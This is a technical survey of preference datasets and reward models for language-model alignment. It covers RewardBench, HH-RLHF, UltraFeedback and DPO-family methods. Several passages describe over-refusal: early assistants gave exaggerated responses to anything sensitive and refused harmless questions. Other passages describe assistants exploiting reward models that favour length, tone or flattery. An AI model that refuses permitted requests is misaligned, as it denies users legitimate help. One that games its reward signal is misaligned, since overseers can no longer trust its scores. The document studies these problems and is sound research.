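The Allen Institute for AI led the development of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Its main part has four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In each pair of replies, one is better for a reason that people have verified, such as a bug in the other's code. A fifth category, Prior Sets, contains older test data, including 6,192 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF but none from the harmless part.

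Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets half the weight of the other categories, partly because of noise. The HH-RLHF pairs are one of four equally weighted sets in that category, so they determine less than 3% of the total score. A reward model that improved from 50% to 70% on them would gain about half a point overall.

Ordinary reward models and DPO models did very differently on the old data. Lambert and colleagues scored replies with the DPO models' implicit rewards.

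| Model | Type | Chat | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Reward model | 96.9% | 74.3% |
| Starling-RM, 34B | Reward model | 96.9% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 2, 70B | DPO | 97.5% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr-β, 7B | DPO | 95.3% | 52.2% |

Tülu 2 and Zephyr-β were popular assistants, yet their implicit rewards predicted the human choices in older preference datasets only slightly better than chance. A low score on such data is therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes. Both models had learned from UltraFeedback, so they may have scored low partly because the older data was unfamiliar. However, the Starling reward models had not trained on these older datasets either, and the 34-billion-parameter one still scored over 71%.

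Other high scores on Prior Sets are less impressive because the models, including UltraRM-13B, had trained on data from the same sources. In RewardBench's safety tests, UltraRM-13B preferred a refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, though it correctly preferred an answer for 95% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. A reward model can evidently train on HH-RLHF and similar data and still fail at harmlessness, one of the dataset's two objectives.

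Researchers have since moved away from the old test sets. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, average only RewardBench's four main categories. Their table lists a reward model based on Llama 3 8B twice, with identical category scores but totals of 83.6 and 84.7. The lower total matches RewardBench's original formula, which includes Prior Sets, and the higher one leaves them out. Ye and colleagues also use RM-Bench, a later benchmark that varies the style of replies to catch reward models that rely on length or tone.

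HH-RLHF is still commonly used as training data. Ye and colleagues trained their reward model on a mixture of eight public preference datasets from the RLHFlow project, which includes 115,396 pairs from HH-RLHF. That is about 72% of HH-RLHF's training pairs and close to the 118,263 in its helpful part, so the mixture may contain only that part. If so, the reward model was trained on the helpful pairs, in which the chosen reply is usually longer, without the harmless pairs, which would favor shorter replies.

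### Does accuracy predict a better assistant?

Developers want an accurate reward model because they expect it to produce a better assistant. Lambert and colleagues left this link to be tested next. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests it by calculating how measures of a reward model correlate with human ratings of the assistants trained with it. Its tests use a separate set of human choices and questions on mathematics, science and coding.

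Some evidence links higher reward-model benchmark scores to better assistants. Ye and colleagues trained their reward model to rely less on length, tone and flattery, which raised its RewardBench score to 87.8. Assistants that used it also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than those that used an ordinary reward model.

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of an assistant during training did not match the reward model's predictions. Training pushes an assistant toward replies that score unusually high, and the test split contains few of these. A reward model can therefore rank 72% of ordinary pairs correctly and still misscore the replies that training makes more common.

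To study this without collecting new ratings, Bai and colleagues divided the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Both reward models were trained on ratings from the same crowdworkers, so they may repeat the same mistakes, which this method can miss.

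A larger reward model is not always more useful, though. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) found in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that reward models worked better as filters for training data when they were small relative to the language model. That experiment used a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, and a language model with only 160 million parameters.

### A reward model as the gold standard

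Morimura and colleagues also used a reward model in place of human judges. They call it the "gold" reward model because they treat its scores as the truth. Their method, filtered DPO, is meant for datasets in which some chosen replies are poor. It works like this:

1. Train a small reward model, the proxy, on the preference pairs.
2. Before each pass through the data, let the language model write a reply to every prompt.
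3. Score that reply and the chosen reply with the proxy.
4. Discard the pair if the model's own reply scores higher.
5. Run DPO on the remaining pairs.

The HH-RLHF experiment used Pythia-2.8B and treated the dataset's replies as high-quality human writing, although Anthropic's models had written them. Those replies made up a quarter of the data. The SFT model generated the rest, and the gold reward model chose between its replies. The same gold model then scored the trained models, with GPT-4o as a second judge. The SFT model's average gold score was set to zero.

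| Part | Method | Gold score | GPT-4o win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpful | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmless | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmless | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

A gold reward model is a sound choice for testing whether a method can recover a known target from limited data. On AlpacaFarm, for example, Morimura and colleagues used one to control the quality of the chosen replies. In one version of the data, the chosen reply was the best of 16 by gold score. In another, the chosen reply in half of the pairs was the better of only two. DPO did worse on the mixed version, while PPO did about equally well on both. This comparison would have been much harder with human choices, because the researchers could not have controlled the quality of the replies so precisely.

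The test becomes circular when researchers use the same reward model to train and score an assistant and then claim that people would prefer the result. Suppose the reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus a bonus for some irrelevant feature, such as length. If method A raises quality by 0.3 and the bonus by 0.5, its score rises by 0.8. If method B raises quality by 0.6 and the bonus by 0.1, its score rises by 0.7. The reward model would rank A first even though B produces better replies.

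Filtered DPO falls between the two cases. The filter used only the proxy, but the gold model had labelled most of the data, so the gold model's biases could pass into both the proxy and the trained model. DPO and filtered DPO were both trained on these labels, so comparing them is fairer than relying on either score alone. GPT-4o also ranked filtered DPO first on both parts, so its advantage does not depend only on the gold model's scoring.

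Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, provide a more troubling case. Their method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts its internal states while it writes. A small network trained on UltraRM's scores determines the adjustments, and UltraRM also scores the results. Three language models separately compared the replies with the dataset's chosen ones on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts. The base model here is Vicuna-7B:

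| Method | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | GPT-5.1 | UltraRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% | −5.591 |
| RE-Control, an older editing method | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% | −5.408 |
| Pref-CTRL | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% | −5.288 |

All three language-model judges ranked DPO first, but UltraRM ranked it last. Both editing methods had trained on UltraRM's scores and DPO had not, so we would expect this pattern if the scoring were circular. The judges have their own biases and could still be wrong. With a second base model, Hermes-3-8B, they disagreed about whether DPO or Pref-CTRL was better. Even so, UltraRM's score is weak evidence for a method that optimizes it.

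### One score for two instructions

Pairwise accuracy counts every choice in HH-RLHF the same way, although the crowdworkers followed different instructions in the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. To measure how much this matters, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture of helpful and harmless pairs in steps of 10%. A model trained only on helpful pairs scored far below chance (50%) on the harmless test, and a model trained only on harmless pairs scored far below chance on the helpful test.

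A numerical example shows what happens when one reward model learns from both kinds of choice. Someone asks how to open a locked car without the key. One reply gives full instructions, and the other refuses. Suppose that separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness give these scores:

| | Instructions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | −1 |
| Harmlessness | −1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted 50/50 | 0.25 | 0 |
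| Weighted 30% helpful, 70% harmless | −0.45 | 0.4 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 95% of workers who judge helpfulness prefer the instructions, and only 8% of those who judge harm do. If both groups' choices go into one dataset and a share $f$ of them are about helpfulness, the instructions win with probability

$$0.95f + 0.08(1-f)$$

If 73% of the choices are based on helpfulness, as in HH-RLHF, the instructions are preferred 72% of the time, and a single reward model would score them about 0.9 higher than the refusal. If only 30% are, it would score the refusal about 0.7 higher, even though people's opinions of the two replies are the same. With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, developers can choose the balance themselves. In this example, the instructions score higher overall whenever helpfulness gets more than about 45% of the weight.

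The example assumes that the reward model can't identify which instruction a worker followed. In HH-RLHF, the prompt often reveals this, because a question about dinner usually comes from the helpful part and one about theft from the harmless part. Bai and colleagues suggest that reward models may first recognize the type of request and then apply the matching standard. They also built a detector using only the helpful prompts. Given one prompt from each part, it ranked the harmless-part prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time. Adding ten examples from the harmless part raised this to 94%.

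Larger reward models seem to recognize the type of request more easily. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues gave the harmless pairs ten times as much weight in the loss. Accuracy on helpful pairs dropped by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Adding comparisons of summaries to the training data did not reduce large reward models' accuracy on either task, so mixing tasks does not by itself cause the difficulty.

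### Weights, merged models and hidden context

A simple way to keep the two aims apart is to train a reward model for each and give the assistant a weighted sum of their scores. Changing the weights then means training again. Rewarded Soups avoids this by training one assistant per reward and averaging their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{k} w_k\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the parameters of the assistant trained on reward $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. Developers can change the balance in seconds, but they have to train and store a separate assistant for each reward. The average of two models also may not be the best model for a given balance.

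Another approach is to write the weights into the prompt and train a single model to follow them. MO-ODPO does this with an online version of DPO. The model writes two replies, each reward model picks its own winner, and the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k} w_k\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(y_w^{(k)},\, y_l^{(k)}\big)$$

The refusal about the locked car could be the preferred reply in the sum's harmlessness term and the rejected reply in its helpfulness term. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* adds a second loss that makes replies written under different weights easier to tell apart.

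The paper compares these methods on HH-RLHF prompts by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a method covers. If one setting scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 2, each covers a rectangle with an area of 2. The rectangles overlap in an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 3. A method can raise its hypervolume by improving both scores or by offering a wider range of trade-offs between them.

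| Method | Helpful and harmless | With humour as a third aim |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.68 | 1.82 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| The paper's new method | 1.98 | 5.84 |

The two columns can't be compared because one measures an area and the other a volume. The same open-source reward models appear to have guided the new method's training and scored its results, so the table shows how well the methods score on those reward models. It doesn't show whether users would notice the difference.

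All these methods require someone to name the aims in advance. Often the data don't include the reason for a disagreement, which researchers call hidden context. It might be the instruction a worker received, or that one worker takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point to distributional reward models as one way to address this, since they predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

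In the car example, the range would run from −1.5 to 2 for the instructions and from −1 to 1 for the refusal. A developer who wants to avoid the worst outcome could compare the lower ends and choose the refusal, if the scores are on a common scale. One who compares the averages would choose the instructions. The method detects disagreement without needing labels for its cause, but it can't show whether the disagreement comes from different values, different readings of a word or carelessness.

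### The dispute over the trade-off

Bai and colleagues saw this conflict in many of their early assistants, which gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. They concluded that they had trained these assistants too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal scores well on harmful requests and is easier to learn than a helpful answer.

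Bai and colleagues partly blamed their own data. Conversations in the harmless part continued from the worse reply, so the training data rarely included a good response to a harmful request after the first turn. They would have liked an assistant that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". At the time, they used more prompts from the helpful part in training, and they advised others to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

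According to Chehbouni and colleagues, this caveat got lost. Half of the 100 papers they surveyed describe the trade-off as a consequence of making models safe, without considering that crude objectives or poor data might cause it. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers use the trade-off to excuse failures that don't involve a real conflict. Refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group, for example, makes nobody safer. They also argue that developers create much of the apparent conflict by leaving ethical questions until the end of development.

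The auditors concede that helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict on some requests. For example, a model can't give a user step-by-step instructions for killing someone and still be harmless. More data or a larger model will not remove that conflict.

A model can become safer without becoming less helpful overall. Suppose that 50 of 100 requests are dangerous and the other 50 only sound dangerous. A model that can't tell them apart refuses, on average, one safe request for every dangerous one, while a model that can tell them apart perfectly could refuse all the dangerous requests and answer the rest. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and HH-RLHF has few good examples to learn this from.

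In Anthropic's own results, the largest reward models did better than smaller ones on the helpfulness and harmlessness data at once, and depended less on the proportions of the two. Preference-optimization experiments on HH-RLHF usually train small models, which are therefore likely to show a sharper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness than larger models trained on the same pairs.

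## Whether results carry over to newer preference data

Anthropic finished collecting HH-RLHF in 2022. Researchers have since released preference data with more varied tasks and replies from stronger models, often with a language model as the judge. A few papers have tested the same methods on both HH-RLHF and newer data, so readers can check whether the methods rank the same way on each.

### What changed in the data

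The main alternative to HH-RLHF is UltraFeedback, from 2023. Its 64,000 prompts come from several older collections, including conversations people had with ChatGPT and questions that rest on a false premise. A mix of open and proprietary models wrote four replies to each prompt. GPT-4 then gave every reply an overall score and separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

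The usual version turns these scores into pairs by choosing the reply with the highest overall score and rejecting one of the other three at random. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs for this version. If the four replies to a prompt score 9, 8, 6 and 3, the rejected reply may be one, three or six points below the chosen one, and DPO treats all three cases the same way.

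The Allen Institute for AI used UltraFeedback for Tülu 2 and later built a larger mix for Tülu 3. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues call this mix TuluDPO in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). It has about 270,000 pairs, judging from the sizes they give for their own smaller datasets, and overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's prompts but makes new pairs. To reduce the number of labels needed, it uses active learning, in which a program picks the comparisons that should teach the model most.

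Newer work also pays more attention to where the replies come from. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the exact version of the model being trained. Lambert's RLHF Book uses the term more loosely for preference data, to mean replies from the current family of models. Each model has its own writing style, so a comparison between two replies from other models may be of little use in judging the replies the model being trained would give.

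HH-RLHF is off-policy for everyone outside Anthropic, and UltraFeedback is off-policy for most of its users, but researchers can make on-policy pairs from the prompts of either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) has the current model answer each UltraFeedback prompt twice and uses PairRM, a small model that compares replies, to pick the better answer. It also relabels the original UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM, so that the two sets of pairs differ in which models wrote the answers but not in how the answers were judged. The same method works on HH-RLHF, but it discards everything except the prompts, including the human choices.

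### One model trained on fourteen datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared HH-RLHF directly with newer data. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, which is based on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. Every run used the same settings, with a β of 0.01 and three passes over the data. They then tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores.

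| Training data | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
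| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The sixth category, factual knowledge, hardly changed with any dataset. People labelled the first three datasets in the table, and language models labelled Nectar and UltraFeedback.

HH-RLHF gave the best results of the human-labelled datasets, but HelpSteer came within 0.1 points of it with one-seventeenth as many pairs. Nearly all of HH-RLHF's gain came from truthfulness, which Ivison and colleagues measured with a single benchmark, TruthfulQA. The average across the other five categories fell by 0.3 points with HH-RLHF and rose by 2.5 with UltraFeedback.

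In a 2024 experiment, the effects of DPO depended on the preference dataset, even with the same model and settings. Training on HH-RLHF made the model more truthful, slightly worse at reasoning and coding, and barely better at following instructions. Training on UltraFeedback improved instruction following by 8.6 points and reasoning by 3.1.

The team would also have seen little reason to use PPO. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on several datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, PPO averaged 57.9 and DPO 57.8. On UltraFeedback, PPO averaged 62.2 and DPO 61.0. The HH-RLHF averages were close because differences between the methods cancelled out: PPO was 1.7 points better at coding and 1.0 better at reasoning, but 2.0 worse at truthfulness.

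The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of method. With equal numbers of pairs, training on UltraFeedback instead of HH-RLHF added 3.2 points for DPO and 4.3 for PPO. Increasing the HH-RLHF set from 60,908 pairs to 158,530 raised DPO's average by only 0.3 points.

The benchmarks somewhat favour UltraFeedback. They test coding, mathematics and following exact instructions, which are closer to UltraFeedback's varied tasks than to HH-RLHF's chats with crowdworkers, and none of them measures how well a model holds a conversation. The results also come from one family of models that was current in 2024. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the work with Llama 3 8B, and PPO again beat DPO, 64.9 to 64.1, but they did not include HH-RLHF.

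### Why UltraFeedback did better

Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the replies mattered surprisingly little, which counts against the weak replies in HH-RLHF as an explanation. They used GPT-4's scores to divide the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middling and weak groups, and made 10,000 pairs from each group's replies. After DPO, the averages were 57.3 with the strong group's replies, 58.1 with the middling group's and 57.5 with the weak group's.

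The choice of prompts made a larger difference. Training on pairs from only one of UltraFeedback's sources gave averages from 56.7 to 58.9, and each source scored highest in at least one category. The 2,339 pairs built on false-premise questions gave 57.8, the same as 60,908 pairs from HH-RLHF. The sources differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, but every source scored at least 2.1 points below the full dataset's 61.0.

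HH-RLHF's narrow range of prompts and noisy labels may therefore limit its usefulness more than its old replies do. This applies only to preference training, because Ivison and colleagues skipped the usual step of training the model to imitate HH-RLHF's chosen replies, where poor replies do direct harm.

The scoring method also affected the result. When Ivison and colleagues selected the chosen reply by averaging GPT-4's scores across aspects, the trained model scored 61.0, compared with 60.3 when they used GPT-4's overall score. They attribute the difference to the separate aspect scores and note that HelpSteer, which also has them, did well for its size. A 0.7-point gap between two training runs is weak evidence on its own.

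Adding more varied data to the reward model's training set did not improve PPO's results. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and four other datasets. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, far above the 61.0 of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone. But the assistant trained with the mixed-data reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the assistant trained with the UltraFeedback model.

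### A separate β for every pair

Wu and colleagues had tried to set a separate β for each pair in β-DPO and found that it worked badly. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found another way to do it and tested their method, ε-DPO, on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each pair, it considers a slightly lower and a slightly higher value:

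$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With β at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, these are about 0.099 and 0.101. The method then asks which value would make the model separate the chosen reply from the rejected one more clearly. Training a model at each value would be far too expensive, so ε-DPO estimates the answer from the scores that the current model and the reference model give to each possible next token, $f_\theta$ and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A model trained with the lower β should behave roughly like

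$$(1+\varepsilon)\,f_\theta - \varepsilon\,f_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

and one trained with the higher β like the same formula with the sign of ε reversed. If the separation improves steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower value. If it improves steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

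The two experiments differ in much more than the dataset:

| | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both chat models | Gemma 2 2B after SFT on the chosen replies |
| Pairs | The models' own replies, with PairRM's labels | Anthropic's replies, with crowdworkers' labels |
| Test | Three chatbot benchmarks | Win rate against the chosen replies, with PairRM as judge |
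| Rivals | DPO and ten others | DPO and TR-DPO |

On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 46.4% with ε-DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO, 40.3% with DPO, and 43.5% and 42.8% with two versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The HH-RLHF results appear only in a chart, in which the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. TR-DPO moved further from the reference model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same distance.

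The new method comes first on both datasets, but only DPO and TR-DPO were compared with it on both. Its lead on UltraFeedback also depends on the measure. Without the length correction, both versions of TR-DPO score higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 47.2% and 46.8% against 44.9%. With Mistral on the Arena-Hard benchmark, it placed seventh of ten methods. Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' UltraFeedback scores from earlier papers but trained the HH-RLHF models themselves with shared settings, so the HH-RLHF experiment, though smaller, is better controlled in one respect.

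They also used HH-RLHF to examine the reasoning behind β-DPO, which raises β when the implicit rewards of the two replies are far apart. On average, the pairs for which ε-DPO raises β have smaller reward gaps than those for which it lowers β. The two methods therefore tend to adjust β in opposite directions, yet each beat DPO on HH-RLHF in its own paper. This suggests that a higher win rate is not enough to confirm the explanation given for a new loss.

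In one of the pairs that Lee and colleagues print, a user who loves the singer Bessie Smith wants to know more about her background. The chosen reply says hello and offers two links, while the rejected one attempts a life story. Lee and colleagues consider this close to a swapped label. A model trained with DPO still scored the chosen reply much higher, so β-DPO would raise β for the pair and ε-DPO would lower it.

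### Eleven methods on both datasets

A closer match between the two experiments comes from He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*. Their method keeps the DPO loss, with its human labels, and adds training on new replies from the model itself, which it scores with DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. The extra part of each update points in the direction

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

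Here $\beta_1$ is the β of the DPO loss, $\beta_2$ is a separate penalty for the new replies, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this part. The log-probability ratio $h_\theta$ is high for replies that DPO training has already made more likely. When $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the update makes those replies even more likely.

This can easily become unstable. With $\lambda$ at 0.03, the model beat the SFT model on 87.8% of HH-RLHF prompts. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, its win rate reached 86.9% during training and then fell to 54.9%, and with $\lambda$ at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The implicit reward is also a poor measure of the quality of the model's own replies. It ranked pairs of these replies the same way as GPT-5.2 in 60% of cases early in training and in 55% at the end.

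He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Ultra-DPO and ten other methods on each dataset, using GPT-5.2 as the judge throughout. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, not corrected for length. The online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO learn from the model's own replies, which a reward model ranks. DAPO is related to GRPO.

| Method | HH-RLHF | Rank | UltraFeedback | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
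| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 1 | 78.4% | 1 |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 2 | 69.2% | 9 |
| IPO | 84.5% | 3 | 72.8% | 5 |
| DPO | 84.3% | 4 | 69.1% | 10 |
| IPO, online | 83.4% | 5 | 74.8% | 2 |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 6 | 71.9% | 7 |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 7 | 69.6% | 8 |
| DPO, online | 81.7% | 8 | 68.9% | 11 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 9 | 74.2% | 3 |
| SimPO, online | 81.2% | 10 | 73.8% | 4 |
| PPO | 80.9% | 11 | 72.5% | 6 |

Apart from first place, the order changes. RLOO drops from second to ninth, and GRPO climbs from ninth to third. For the ten older methods, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only ten methods, a correlation this weak isn't evidence that the order reverses, but it also doesn't support the idea that a good rank on HH-RLHF predicts a good rank on UltraFeedback.

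Noise explains part of the change in rankings. On HH-RLHF, the ten older methods lie within 3.7 points of each other. The test used 1,000 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and PPO's win rate varied by three points between random seeds. The dataset therefore hardly separates these methods. On UltraFeedback they spread over 5.9 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6.

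The effect of online training seems to differ more systematically between the two datasets. On HH-RLHF, the online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO all did worse than the ordinary versions. On UltraFeedback, online training improved IPO and SimPO by about two points and made no difference for DPO. A researcher who tested only on HH-RLHF might have given up on online training. Perhaps the reward models learned less from HH-RLHF's noisy labels, but He and colleagues did not test this.

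The two experiments used the same base model and judge, but they differed in more than the preference pairs. For HH-RLHF, the SFT model was trained on the dataset's chosen replies, while for UltraFeedback it was trained on UltraChat, a separate set of conversations. The UltraFeedback experiment also allowed replies four times as long, and it took its test prompts from AlpacaEval 2 rather than HH-RLHF. Any of these differences could change a method's ranking. The different starting points probably also explain why all the win rates on HH-RLHF are so high, since a model trained to imitate the chosen replies is easy to beat.

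In a third experiment, He and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a newer set of human preferences, and a Llama 3.1 model. Ultra-DPO again came first with 69.3%, followed by DPO with 65.8%, IPO with 64.8%, RLOO with 63.2% and GRPO with 62.6%. Among the four older methods tested on all three datasets, GRPO came last on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 but first on UltraFeedback.

Ultra-DPO's consistent lead is better evidence than a win on HH-RLHF alone. He et al. also tuned every method, which removes a common objection, but their search ranges allowed 100 combinations of settings for Ultra-DPO and 24 for DPO. A method that won on one dataset and lost on the other would also be harder to publish, so the new method in a paper will usually come first on both. The order of the older methods is more informative because nobody had a reason to favor any of them. In Li's experiments, which kept the data fixed and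 changed the size of the model, the order of the methods also changed.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* gives another example of how much one dataset's results depend on the method. With UltraFeedback's original pairs, the average score on four benchmarks rose by 0.036 with DPO, 0.135 with IPO, and 0.181 with SimPO, though one benchmark accounts for most of the difference. On HH-RLHF, Spangher and colleagues had found that IPO barely improved on the starting model.

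### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Another kind of test keeps the trained model and changes only the prompts. *TPMM-DPO* trains Llama 3.2 3B on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, with a tenth of the labels deliberately made wrong, and also tests it on 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4.1-nano compares each reply with the SFT model's.

| Method | HH-RLHF prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
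|---|---|---|
| DPO, first round | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| DPO, second round | 61.5% | 57.4% |
| DPO, third round | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| sDPO | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| rDPO | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| TPMM-DPO with equal weights | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| TPMM-DPO | 68.4% | 58.7% |

sDPO trains on one portion of the data at a time and updates the reference model after each. Every method still beat the SFT model on the new prompts, so some of what the models learned from HH-RLHF does transfer. The top two methods also kept their places. But TPMM-DPO's lead over rDPO shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8, which is well within the sampling error for 1,000 prompts.

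The third round of DPO gives the clearest reason for caution. Compared with the second round, it scored less than two points lower on HH-RLHF prompts but more than six points lower on UltraFeedback prompts, where it ended almost level with the SFT model. A researcher who looked only at HH-RLHF would have missed the loss of nearly all the benefit on UltraFeedback.

After the first round, though, UltraRM-13B, a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, labelled the model's new replies. Training on these labels may have helped the models on UltraFeedback prompts.

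Methods that select data face a further difficulty when they move to another dataset. *DEFT* first works out from the raw data how chosen and rejected replies differ. It uses this difference to filter the pairs and also to compute an extra reward, $R_Q$, which it adds to whatever training method $m$ it is combined with:

$$L_{\mathrm{DEFT}\text{-}m} = L_m - \omega\,R_Q$$

The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the reward. Both the filter and the reward depend on the dataset they came from. If the chosen replies are mostly longer than the rejected ones, as in the helpful part of HH-RLHF, or mostly evasive, as in much of the harmless part, the method could strengthen that tendency. Success on HH-RLHF can show that the procedure works on that dataset, but using it on UltraFeedback requires extracting a new difference, which may be a better or worse guide.

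### UltraFeedback as a second default

Researchers have begun to choose UltraFeedback because earlier papers used it, which is also why they choose HH-RLHF. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) gives consistency with prior work as its reason for using the dataset. Such consistency is useful, but UltraFeedback has its own weaknesses.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback and has GPT-4 evaluate the replies with the same instructions it used to score the dataset. A model that has learned GPT-4's preferences, including any preference for long or confident answers, is then rated higher for matching them. HH-RLHF avoids this circularity because people chose the preferred replies, and a language model only judges the results.

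"UltraFeedback" also refers to several sets of pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* describes the rejected reply as a random pick from the three replies not chosen, while *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* describes it as the lowest-scoring reply. The second rule would produce easier pairs with wider score gaps. Ivison and colleagues used another version, which averages the aspect scores.

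Some of the original prompts came from TruthfulQA, a popular test, so a model could train on the same questions it is later tested on. Ivison and colleagues removed those prompts for their main comparison. They also trained a model on 811 of them alone, and its truthfulness score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. The overlap may therefore distort scores less than one would fear, though 811 pairs is very little training data.

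Djuhera and colleagues examined UltraFeedback alongside four other open datasets. They trained the same models on each with fixed settings and averaged 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
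| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The ORPO mix is a dataset, not the training method of the same name. TuluDPO was the best of the five existing datasets for all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tried, including these two. Its lead may be partly due to size, since it is more than four times as large as UltraFeedback and they did not test the datasets at equal size. UltraFeedback added only 1.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, compared with 4.2 in the 2024 study. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, but UltraFeedback's advantage in the 2024 study should not be taken as a fixed property of the data.

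They also had a separate reward model score both replies in every pair. In TuluDPO, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it scored the chosen reply higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. On HH-RLHF, reward models score the crowdworkers' choice higher almost as often, in roughly 67% to 75% of test pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so not every mismatch means the label is wrong. But replacing crowdworkers with GPT-4 does not seem to have eliminated doubtful labels.

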